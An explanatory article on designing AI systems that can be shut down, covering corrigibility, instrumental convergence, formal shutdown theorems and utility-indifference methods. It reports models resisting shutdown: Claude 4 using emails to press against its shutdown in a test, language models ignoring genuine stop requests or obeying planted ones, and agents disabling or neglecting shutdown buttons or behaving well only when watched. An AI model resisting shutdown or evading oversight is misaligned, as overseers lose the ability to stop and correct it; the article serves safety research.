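# Designing AI systems that can be shut down and that have limited access to information

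## Off-switches and information limits: what they are and what they are for

An off-switch lets people stop an AI system. An information limit restricts what the system can learn, read or reach. For example, developers may leave some material out of its training text, keep some files from it while it works, or cut its internet connection. Engineers also use both measures on ordinary software and machinery. AI safety researchers study them separately because some AI systems choose their own steps towards a goal and may choose ones their builders did not expect, including steps that affect the switch or the limit.

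Both measures should reduce harm even when the system's goals are wrong and nobody has yet found the fault. An operator can stop a system that behaves oddly and look for the cause afterwards. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) expect such faults because programmers are less likely to get goals exactly right at the first attempt as those goals grow more complex. In one of their examples, two researchers used an automatic search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the solutions met the letter of the specification by turning the circuit board's tracks into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

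In *The Off-Switch Problem*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Amsterdam, Nalisnick considers a system whose own measure of good and bad outcomes matches people's interests perfectly, with stopping counted as zero. Such a system would stop by itself whenever it expected to do net harm. Ignoring a stop order would do no damage, because the system would continue only when continuing did good, so nobody would need an off-switch. In practice, developers can only approximate the right measure, so people want to be able to stop the system even when it is doing well by its own measure. Nayebi (2026) argues that developers who cannot specify all of human value can still aim for the narrower goal of a system that stays open to correction.

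An off-switch helps only if somebody notices the trouble in time. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Where a machine handles data faster than its operators can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". An information limit applies from the start, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing trouble. But somebody has to guess in advance which information or access will prove dangerous, and the limit may remove useful abilities along with harmful ones. Researchers call performance lost to a safety measure a safety tax. Off-switches can reduce performance too, and Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the technical methods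 proposed for making agents easy to shut down impose a high safety tax.

Alan Turing discussed the switch before Wiener did. In a 1951 BBC broadcast, he imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, and added that people should feel humbled even so. In 1993 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued that confining a mind much faster than its keepers' was impractical. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 set out the thesis of instrumental convergence, that the same means, such as staying switched on, are useful for many different goals. Soares and colleagues then gave the design problem a name and a first mathematical model. Their paper was first released on 18 October 2014, according to *New paper* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. They presented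 it at a workshop in Texas the following January.

### What "off-switch" can mean

In the plainest sense, an off-switch is a means of stopping a machine, such as a power cable, a command that ends a process, or a script that shuts down a group of servers. For an ordinary machine, little else matters. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero almost certainly does not know that people could shut it down, and it cannot prevent them, so whether it stops depends only on what people want.

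Even the plain sense of shutdown requires some care in defining what counts as stopped. Soares and colleagues consider a system that is halfway through constructing a building. Dropping control of the heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but taking down what it has built first would keep parts of the system running for hours or days. Designers therefore have to specify a safe state, in which they can leave the system stopped without causing harm. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, also consider any subagents (programs that act on the system's behalf) when judging whether a system has shut down.

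"Off-switch" can also refer to the system's own disposition to stop. According to Nalisnick, a person's decision to use the switch is the last step with traditional technology, but an AI agent must then in effect agree to stop. Thornley contrasts MuZero with an imagined machine called Robot, which has a goal, knows about the switch, and can disable it. A working switch is not enough to stop Robot, because whether it stops depends partly on its goal. Most of the theoretical literature is about this disposition.

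A system should stop only for someone with the authority to order it, because otherwise a stranger could halt it by planting an order in a file. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven language models working on command-line tasks responded to stop requests meant as genuine and to others planted in the data they were reading. At first, the models had no means of checking where a request came from. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to comply with only 4.0% of the genuine requests, but it also stopped for 26 of the 32 planted ones. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none of the planted requests, but failed to comply with 47.5% of the genuine ones. Thirty-two trials with a single wording are too few to establish the rates, and one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did fairly well on both kinds of request. Still, a model can evidently score well on compliance because it trusts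 requests too readily. In their main runs, the researchers gave the models a tool for checking a cryptographic signature on each request, so that a refusal would reveal more about a model's willingness to stop and less about its doubts over who was asking.

### Where an information limit can apply

Developers can limit what a model knows by removing chosen material from its training text before training, which is called data filtering. A model trained without instructions for growing a pathogen should be less able to supply them. This limit remains no matter who runs the model, at least until someone trains it further.

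Operators can also limit which files, messages and web pages a system reads while it runs, and which facts it can read about its own situation. They can change these limits from one task to the next. A 2025 test by Lynch and colleagues, which Thorstad describes, shows why these limits matter for shutdown. Anthropic's Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock, and it used other information from the emails to press for the shutdown to be cancelled. Without access to the mailbox, it would not have known about the plan.

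Other limits restrict what the system can send out or act on. The usual tool is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. A stricter and older proposal is the "oracle", a system that its builders allow only to answer questions.

An opening at one of these points can undo a restriction at another. A model with filtered training data can look up the missing material if it is allowed to browse the web. Information limits also affect the off-switch, since MuZero is easy to stop because it has no information about the switch and cannot reach it. Thornley lists the connections that laboratories have been giving newer agents (web browsing, robot limbs, text channels to people). Each connection makes an agent more useful but less isolated from its off-switch than MuZero is.

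### The vocabulary of agents

Theorists discuss shutdown in terms borrowed from decision theory. An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. When the agent is unsure what will happen, it calculates expected utility by multiplying each outcome's number by the probability of that outcome and adding the results. Soares and colleagues use the example of a coin toss in which heads is worth 10 and tails 0. The toss has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5, so an agent that maximises expected utility would prefer it to a certain outcome worth 4 but would choose a certain outcome worth 6 over the toss. Off-switches are difficult because, if the agent likewise gives 10 to continuing to run and 0 to shutting down, anything that makes shutdown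 less likely raises its expected utility.

A policy is the rule that determines what an agent does in every situation it might observe. In reinforcement learning, developers train the policy rather than write it by hand. The agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and a training procedure adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Rewards arrive over time, so developers must also decide how much later ones count. Discounting multiplies a reward by a fixed factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away counts as 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1.

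Thornley calls an agent perfectly patient if it does not discount future utility at all, so that it is indifferent to the order in which the same utilities arrive. Patience matters because shutdown deprives an agent only of its future. An agent that cared only about its next step would have almost nothing to lose, but Thornley expects that people would find it of little use because it would seem to be "flailing wildly".

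It is debatable whether present-day systems have utility functions, or goals in any strict sense. Thornley avoids the question by using such terms only to describe behaviour, so saying that MuZero wants to checkmate its opponent means that it acts as if it did. His model also does not include reward. It describes what an agent prefers after training, so it does not require that the agent adopted the training reward as its goal.

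### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. They set four conditions as a minimum:

1. The agent at least tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive the programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least notifies the programmers.
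4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems. Any new agents that it creates must be corrigible too.

(The same paper contains a separate list of five requirements for the utility function in its model of a shutdown button. Nayebi paraphrases that list as the definition of corrigibility, so the two are easy to confuse.)

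Soares and colleagues want an agent to have no incentive to violate these conditions. They think it unwise to build a system that would resist its creators if it could, since a system more intelligent than its creators might find a way around limits that seemed solid. This counts against relying on information limits alone, but it is a weaker objection to using them while nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent lacks such an incentive.

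Thornley's shutdown problem is that of designing an agent that

1. shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button,
2. does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursues goals competently.

This requires much less in the way of correction. An agent could meet the requirement in full and still leave a broken button unrepaired, resist changes to its program, deceive its programmers about matters unrelated to the button, or build successors that have no button. Thornley notes that corrigibility also requires repair, openness to modification, and the same behaviour as the agent creates subagents. The narrower requirement may still provide much of the value. Carey and Everitt, who also consider only a single stop instruction, observe that a system is unlikely to resist further corrections once it has shut down.

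Requiring competence rules out the trivial solution of a machine that does nothing and is therefore perfectly safe to stop. Thornley worries that if researchers can offer only useless agents that are easy to shut down, developers may choose to build useful ones that are not easy to shut down.

Thorstad accepts the general problem but changes some of its terms. He replaces the button with a shutdown request, which suits language models because they can receive a stop instruction as text. He also drops the rule against causing a shutdown, because he does not assume that it would be bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. Soares and colleagues included such a rule because an agent that valued shutdown more than its work might deliberately do harm to make the programmers press the button. Thorstad seems right about the wording, since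 a literal reading could forbid even an honest warning to the operators. The danger remains, however, and a rule that allowed truthful warnings but forbade other ways of causing a shutdown would probably satisfy both sides.

### What the evidence can show

Thornley proves that agents which meet certain innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button. He treats the result as a guide to design, since designers can be sure that an agent will leave the button alone only if they are sure that it violates at least one of the conditions. Whether a given system does so depends on that system and can't be settled by a proof. Thorstad adds that arguments from instrumental convergence support conclusions about catastrophe only with further premises about what else an agent values and how strongly.

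Experiments show how particular systems behaved under conditions set by researchers, and those conditions can greatly affect the results. Biyani and colleagues found that Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9% of trials on one set of programming tasks and in 11.7% on a set of command-line tasks, with the signature check in place and the same six shutdown messages in both. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions about resistance from one study of one task with nothing serious at stake, and the same caution applies to a study in which every model stops.

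Operators' documents and laws, some of which require a means of stopping the system, show what someone has promised or must do, but not whether the mechanism works. Incident records come from systems in actual use, where nobody chose the conditions in advance or arranged a second run with a different safeguard for comparison. One well-documented incident is enough to prove that a failure is possible, but it cannot show how often such failures happen, because there is seldom any count of the times similar systems stopped on request or stayed within their limits.

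## Theory: why an agent with a goal may avoid being switched off

An agent has a reason to avoid shutdown if it has a goal that it can pursue better while it is running, even if it does not value its own existence. Omohundro and Bostrom built the thesis of instrumental convergence on reasoning of this kind. Bostrom distinguished final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. Omohundro called the instrumental goals that many agents would share "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody specifically counteracts them.

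### The coffee-fetching robot

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known illustration in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). A robot has the objective of fetching coffee, and it will fail if someone switches it off on the way. As Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In steps, the argument is:

1. The agent has a goal that it has not yet achieved.
2. It expects to do worse by that goal if someone switches it off.
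3. It knows that people can switch it off, and it has some way of making this less likely.
4. It chooses whichever action it expects to serve the goal best.
5. It therefore interferes with the switch, unless interfering costs more than it gains.
6. None of this depends on what the goal is, so agents with very different goals should behave alike in this respect.

Russell made the same claim about the goals of curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi. Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, stresses that Russell expected the behaviour from "more or less any definite objective", which allows exceptions. Step 3 does not hold for MuZero, because it has no information about the switch, and step 2 would not hold for an agent whose goal was to shut down.

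Conitzer describes a similar result in video games, where Burda and colleagues studied agents that learned by seeking out the unfamiliar. These agents avoided dying because death sent them back to the start of the game, which was already familiar.

Thorstad objects that an agent may have several goals. The robot may aim both to fetch the coffee and to respect the wishes of the person reaching for the switch. Resisting shutdown would serve the first goal but violate the second, so predicting what the robot will do requires knowing how strongly it holds each.

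A partial answer comes from Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, who works with a single utility function over final outcomes. Such a function already weighs the coffee against the respect. Tarsney imagines drawing the function at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and asks what the resulting agent would choose. A destroyed agent has only one prospect left. A surviving agent could, with some idealisation, get that same prospect by doing nothing, and it has other options besides. A random agent is therefore more likely to choose survival than destruction, and it may accept some cost or risk to survive. (The idealisation can fail. Operators who discover that a system has resisted them will react, so resisting and then doing nothing may not lead to the same future as stopping.)

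But developers do not choose goals at random, and they try to instil respect for people, among other things. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), expects systems that plan strategically "in pursuit of problematic objectives" to have incentives to seek power by default. He also allows that developers who actively try to train such behaviour away may not find it very hard. The disagreement with Thorstad is therefore about how much training makes an agent's overall set of goals differ from a random one.

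### Counting goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns part of the thesis into theorems. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, with a finite set of states. Each action moves the agent from one state to another with known probabilities. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can enter but never leave.

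The claim about "most" reward functions is based on taking any one reward function and rearranging which state gets which reward. Suppose an agent can either settle permanently in one of three places or shut down, and the rewards for these four outcomes are 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and the agent does better by staying on in the other eighteen. With 99 places to settle, shutdown would be best in only one arrangement in a hundred. This count works for an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited run, because only where the agent ends up affects that average.

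Pac-Man illustrates the result if the rules of the game stay the same but the reward function (the scoring) varies. In one position, going left means immediate death and a "game over" screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible lasting outcomes. Most reward functions make it optimal not to go left, even though few of them resemble the real score.

Some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial, as the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in a remark Tarsney quotes, but the one Turner and colleagues use does not. Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many goals. They constructed a small environment in which the action leading to more power (0.75 against 0.67) was optimal with a probability of only one third.

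The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Trained systems are rarely optimal, and Turner and colleagues say that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the tendency to seek power does not require optimality. It also appears in many other ways of making decisions, provided they are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing the goal can change the choice.

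Tarsney finds a different limit, which is that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it is impossible to tell which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals. Survival versus destruction is an unusually clear case, but the choice between complying with a stop order and resisting it is less clear, because resisting can use up resources or provoke a reaction.

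### What training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals that fit an agent's training, rather than every possible reward function, because developers reward only some behaviour. They call these goals the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible.

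The set of goals that fit an agent's training can be large. In the game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the end. The goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level fit this training equally well. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or carry on. They assume that it visited none of the states it can now reach during training. Their proof depends on swapping two rewards:

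1. Take any goal that fits the training and makes shutdown the best choice in the new situation.
2. Find a state that the agent could reach and keep returning to. The agent collects the reward for shutting down only once, but it collects the reward for this other state at every visit.
3. Swap the two rewards. Neither state came up in training, so the altered goal fits the training exactly as well as the original did.
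4. Under the altered goal, a sufficiently patient agent carries on.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent can reach the other state at once and stay there. Staying is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times the reward for a single visit. If shutdown has a reward of 30 and the other state a reward of 2, the agent shuts down, because 30 is more than 20. If the two rewards are swapped, it carries on, because 300 is more than 2. But an agent that carries on before the swap does not always shut down after it. With a reward of 10 for shutdown and 2 for the other state, the agent carries on both before and after the swap.

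So every goal that favours shutdown has at least one partner that does not. If there are *n* suitable states to swap with, each such goal has *n* partners, and at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of all goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. This is at least half of the goals if there is one suitable state, and at least 90 per cent if there are nine. More patient agents give more weight to later visits, which makes more states suitable for the swap.

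To get from a share of goals to a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks at random from the compatible goals. They list this among their simplifying assumptions, along with the assumptions that the agent learns a goal at all, that it is patient, and that no reward is negative. (An agent with only bad prospects ahead might prefer to stop.)

Thorstad disputes the assumption that an agent in an unfamiliar situation picks at random among its options. He imagines a person who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. The person could walk away, steal it, kill it or frighten children with it, but nobody would put the chance of walking away at one in four, because the person has learned from other situations that stealing and cruelty are wrong. Thorstad cites research suggesting that language models also learn general features of situations and apply them to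 new ones. A model that had learned to obey stop requests in familiar settings would probably also obey them in many unfamiliar settings.

The result depends heavily on how likely training makes each goal. Suppose there are nine states to swap with, but training makes each shutdown-favouring goal 81 times as likely as each of its partners. The guaranteed minimum probability of avoiding shutdown then falls from 90 per cent to 9/(9 + 81), or 10 per cent. The swap still works, but it no longer supports a prediction that the agent will resist shutdown.

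Thorstad seems right that equal probabilities describe today's language models poorly, but it is still unclear whether these models learn the right general lesson. CoinRun shows that an agent can generalise competently from the wrong feature. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) describes a worse possibility, in which an agent with unwanted goals behaves well only while it expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Good conduct in training would then be weak evidence about conduct afterwards. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests. The dispute is about how much more likely training makes goals that honour a stop request than goals that do not. The answer depends on the particular training method, so a proof about rearranged rewards cannot settle it.

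### Thornley's theorems

Thornley considers an agent that has finished training. It faces a shutdown button and can do one of three things:

- **Leave** the button alone, so that people keep full control of it.
- **Prevent**, which means trying to make a press less likely.
- **Press**, which means trying to make a press more likely. (Thornley's own label is "Cause"; "Press" is Thorstad's.)

In the setting for the first theorem, these actions affect only the chance that the agent shuts down, and the agent gives up nothing by taking them. Thornley assumes six things about the agent. In the table, a "prospect" is a set of possible futures with the probability the agent gives to each.

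| Condition | In words | Thornley on dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The ranking of two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer. | Shows some promise, but a known design of this type has flaws. |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts its next choice and takes that into account now. | The agent would not think even one step ahead, so it would hardly be useful. |
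| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent cares about results, not about whether it tampered with the button. | The natural candidate, but difficult to train reliably. |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | If two prospects rank equally, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference. | Hard to see how this would help. |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. | Hard to see how this would help. |
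| Better Chances | The agent prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers. | The agent would lack a precondition for sensible choice under uncertainty. |

The first theorem is that an agent meeting all six conditions will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers the prospect of staying on to the prospect of shutting down. If it prefers shutting down, it will reliably choose Press.

The reasoning is short. Because the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, running on after Prevent is just as good to it as running on after Leave or Press. The same is true of shutting down. The three actions therefore differ, as far as the agent is concerned, only in how they divide the probability between running on and shutting down. An agent that prefers running on wants as much of the probability there as it can get, and Prevent gives it the most. For example, let running on be worth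 10 and shutdown 0, and let the chance of a press be 10 per cent after Prevent, 50 per cent after Leave and 90 per cent after Press. The actions are then worth 9, 5 and 1. (The theorem does not need such numbers. A bare preference is enough.)

An agent with no preference either way would escape this conclusion, so Thornley's second theorem concerns how often an agent can lack a preference. It adds the condition of completeness, under which the agent either prefers one of any two prospects or ranks them exactly equal. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and, among runs of the same length, prefers those in which it discovers more. Six short runs, each with a different number of facts from 0 to 5, and six long runs with the same numbers make 36 pairs of one short and one long run. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, because the long runs all differ in value to the agent.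 At most 6 of the 36 pairs can therefore be ties, and in the other 30 or more the agent prefers either the short run or the long one. An agent that makes enough distinctions to be useful will therefore often care whether someone presses the button. Thornley has since explored giving up completeness, the idea behind a proposal known as POST.

Interfering with a shutdown button usually takes time and resources. The third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to interfere. Suppose the fact-finding agent can discover 50 facts now and then shut down. Or it can spend the first step keeping the button unpressed, discover nothing, and then discover 101 facts in the second step before shutting down. Thornley thinks any reasonably useful agent would rather have 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. If an idle second step adds nothing to the 50 facts,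 transitivity implies that the agent will give up the 50 facts to stay on.

The theorem also covers agents that would make sacrifices to cause shutdown. Developers could train for impatience by rewarding early results more than late ones. But an impatient agent is less useful, and the method works only if interfering with the button always requires a greater sacrifice than the agent is willing to make. Patience also strengthens the effect in Krakovna and Kramar's model, so the link with patience is not specific to Thornley's set-up.

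### What a request changes

In Thornley's setting, nobody has yet asked the agent to stop, and Thorstad thinks this matters a good deal. For example, his dog generally prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it, but prefers to drop it once told to. Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step to the model, in which a person may request shutdown before the agent decides what to do about the button.

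A request to shut down can change what the agent believes, because a person who urgently asks it to stop may have seen a danger that it missed. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes may also object to disobeying the request, whatever the results. The change in beliefs is compatible with all six of Thornley's conditions, but the objection to disobeying violates at least one of them, because such an agent cares whether it tampered with the button.

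An invented example shows how a change in beliefs can change whether an agent prefers to shut down. Suppose an agent values normal running at 10, shutdown at 0 and a disaster for people at −1,000. If it puts the chance of disaster at 0.1 per cent, continuing to run is worth 8.99, so it prefers to stay on. An urgent request to shut down raises its estimate to 5 per cent, which makes continuing worth −40.5, so it now prefers to stop. A second agent cares only about its own work and values the disaster at 0. After the same request, continuing is still worth 9.5 to this agent, and by Thornley's first theorem it will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed.

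Thorstad accepts that his reply would fail for an agent that did not care about people, and says his opponents would have to argue that agents will be like this. He also cites Sven Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) as a challenge to the claim about beliefs.

Thornley's paper came out before Thorstad's, but two of its arguments bear on the objection. Thornley argues that getting agents to do what people want has proved difficult, and that engineers have little idea what goes on inside the systems they train. Thornley also doubts that developers who trained an agent to dislike tampering with the button could tell whether the dislike was general enough or strong enough. An agent penalised for blocking the way to the button may learn to avoid only that method, and could still talk people out of pressing the button or have another agent interfere. The dislike might also hold throughout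 training, then give way when the agent finds a chance to achieve far more than it could before.

Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of always doing what people want and still care enough about them not to ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe. Developers would need to train a special dislike of tampering only if the agent's other goals left it willing to tamper. The two are partly answering different questions. Thornley asks what would make designers sure that an agent will leave the button alone, and they can't be sure just because they hope it has picked up some respect for people. Thorstad asks whether the theorem gives a reason to expect disaster. The theorem alone does not, because it does not establish how much real agents will care about people once someone has asked them to stop.

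### From resistance to catastrophe

Thorstad's main complaint is that writers on existential risk slide from the modest claim that some agents would resist shutdown in some situations to the stronger claim they need, that agents would resist when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An agent that tries to finish a set of sums before it stops supports the modest claim but is little evidence for the stronger one. Krakovna and Kramar do not claim to have closed this gap, and they do not argue that their shutdown setting is common or that it involves catastrophe.

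The gap matters because a catastrophe would prevent an agent from achieving many of the goals it might have. The coffee-fetching robot, for example, cannot bring anyone coffee if everyone is dead. To conclude that an agent would resist shutdown even then, one has to assume that it does not value human welfare for its own sake, or that it wants something else enough to outweigh the catastrophe. Tarsney, who defends a version of instrumental convergence, agrees that the argument for catastrophic risk needs further premises. One is that developers cannot be confident they have trained the tendency out of an agent before deploying it. Another is that an agent with superhuman abilities that valued power would be catastrophic for humanity. He is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

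There are two reasons to think that dangerous agents may still resist being switched off. First, Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour better for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and an agent able to cause an existential catastrophe may well have such a chance. Second, agents about to cause a catastrophe are not a representative sample of all agents. Some do not realise what they are doing, and they may learn something they would want to know from a request to stop, as Thorstad expects. But if an agent knows and carries on, its respect for people has already failed to restrain it, and there is less reason to think that a request would. How much of the danger comes from mistaken agents and how much from indifferent ones is an empirical question that none of the theorems addresses.

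Resistance to shutdown would be a serious problem for ordinary operators even if it occurred only in some cases. Operators may need to stop an agent that is deleting the wrong files or spending money it should not, and if the agent resists only in those cases, the shutdown problem is still unsolved.

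## Theory: agents made indifferent to interruption

Thornley's first theorem does not apply to an agent that ranks continuing to run and shutting down exactly equal, but such ties are rare unless someone deliberately creates them. Indifference methods do this by changing an agent's rewards so that shutdown is neither better nor worse for it than continuing. According to *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017), their practical advantage is that programmers can make these changes even to a reward too complex for people to understand fully.

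*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with the example of a guard who keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint that it is turning against people. The guard offers little protection if the AI can seize the detonator first. But if the AI considered its own destruction exactly as good as a successful revolt, it would do best to leave the detonator alone, because seizing it would add a step that could go wrong. People could then stop the AI even though it would be no friendlier than before.

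The programmers cannot set this value by hand, because they do not know how much the AI expects to gain. Armstrong's method calculates it from the AI's utility function. The method compares futures that are identical up to a chosen event, such as a detonation signal. It adds a constant to the utility of the futures in which the event happens, so that their expected utility equals that of the futures in which it does not. The AI still ranks the futures within each group as it did before. Armstrong proved that until the event occurs, such an agent makes the same decisions however likely the event is.

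### Compensation for a shutdown

Soares and colleagues applied the method to a shutdown button. Their agent acts once, observes whether anybody has pressed the button, and then acts again. Its utility function has three parts:

1. A normal utility function scores its work if nobody presses the button.
2. A shutdown utility function scores how well it stops if somebody does.
3. A compensating term, which the agent receives on top of the shutdown score, makes the two cases equal. It is the expected normal utility if nobody presses, minus the expected shutdown utility if somebody does.

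Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 from continuing and 1 from shutting down, the button has a 0.5 chance of being pressed, and disabling it lowers the agent's utility by 1. The compensation is then 10 − 1 = 9.

| | Leave the button alone | Disable the button |
|---|---|---|
| Without compensation | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| With a compensation of 9 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (1 + 9) = 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

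The agent disables the button unless it is compensated for being shut down. With the compensation, it would lose 1 and gain nothing by disabling it, so it leaves the button alone. If the compensation were too large, say 20, shutdown would be worth 21, and the agent would give up 1 to get somebody to press the button.

A fixed compensation becomes wrong when the value of continuing changes. If the agent wins a lottery that raises that value to 1,000, a compensation of 9 is far too small to stop it from disabling the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues therefore recalculate the compensation for each action the agent considers. In longer tasks, they would have to recalculate it for every sequence of actions and observations.

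Whether an agent is indifferent to shutdown also depends on the point from which its expected reward is calculated. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a simple version in which the reward for shutting down equals the reward the agent would expect from continuing once it has reached the button. At that point, stopping is as good as continuing. But it may still be worse than never going near the button, so the agent can have a reason to take another route.

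The agent in Soares and colleagues' model shuts down when somebody presses the button. By then, its next action can't change the compensation, so it picks the action with the best shutdown score.

### Why the agent neglects its button

Suppose the button is broken, and repairing it would reduce the agent's utility by 0.01. The agent expects a utility of 10 if it leaves the button broken. If it makes the repair, it expects 9.99 whether or not anyone presses the button, because of the compensation. It will therefore leave the button broken, however small the loss from a repair.

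The agent treats its successors in the same way. Suppose it is writing a program to take over its work, and including a shutdown button would lower its expected utility from 10 to 9.99. Without the button, the successor would carry on after a stop order and do serious damage, which the shutdown utility function scores at −1,000. The compensation then rises to 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so the agent still expects 10 whether or not the order comes, and it leaves the button out. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop on command, no matter how severely the shutdown utility function penalized the omission.

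Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on a website about AI alignment, traces the fault to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility. Anything that lowers the shutdown utility raises the compensation by the same amount, so an agent able to rewrite its own program would have no reason to keep the part that shuts it down.

A line of algebra shows how far this goes. Let *N* be the expected normal utility if nobody presses, *S* the expected shutdown utility if somebody does, and *p* the probability of a press. The agent's expected utility is

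(1 − *p*) × *N* + *p* × (*S* + *N* − *S*) = *N*.

The agent's choice no longer depends on *S* or *p*. The agent chooses actions only by what they would achieve if nobody pressed the button, just as it would if it were certain that nobody would press it. It need not hold a false belief, since it may correctly assign a press a probability of 0.5, but this doesn't affect its choices. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that making an agent indifferent to an event is in a certain sense equivalent to making it ignorant of the event.

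Indifference to interruption would cause trouble even on a site where the stop button works perfectly. An agent that expected its operators to stop it at noon might still start lifting a heavy load at 11.59, because it would give no weight to the chance of leaving the load in mid-air.

It also gives the agent a strange reason to press its own button. Soares and colleagues again use the coin that is worth 10 for heads and 0 for tails. An agent that merely watches the toss expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so *N* is 10 and the agent builds the arm. It behaves as if arranging to be off after bad luck could prevent the bad luck. An agent that could not reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it was disappointed, so that people would press the button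 for it. If people tended to shut it down after what it regarded as good news, it would also have a reason to change that tendency. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* points out that all of this follows from ordinary maximisation of expected utility, not from anything peculiar to shutdown.

One attempted repair, described on Arbital, is an agent that always gives normal utility a weight of 0.75 and shutdown utility a weight of 0.25, whatever the real chance of a press. This agent could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket lost, and act as if it had a 75 per cent chance of winning. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed that the agent should consider each state of the button as if something outside the situation had set it. The agent would then have no reason to tie the button to a lottery ticket. But people usually press a stop button for a reason, and an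 agent that cannot treat the press as evidence of that reason may misjudge its situation. Arbital presents this kind of flaw as a suspicion, not a demonstrated result.

Soares and colleagues also thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin-toss problem. They were less hopeful about fixing the agent's neglect of buttons and successors, because compensating the agent for lost shutdown utility is central to the method. They seem right, since an agent that must work exactly as it would without a button cannot also spend effort maintaining the button. Designers have to decide how much effort they want it to spend.

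### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies what happens when people repeatedly interrupt an agent while it is still learning. In its example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting a box inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, fetching a box is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting one, and the robot learns to stay inside. The operator meant to get the robot out of the rain but accidentally changed its task.

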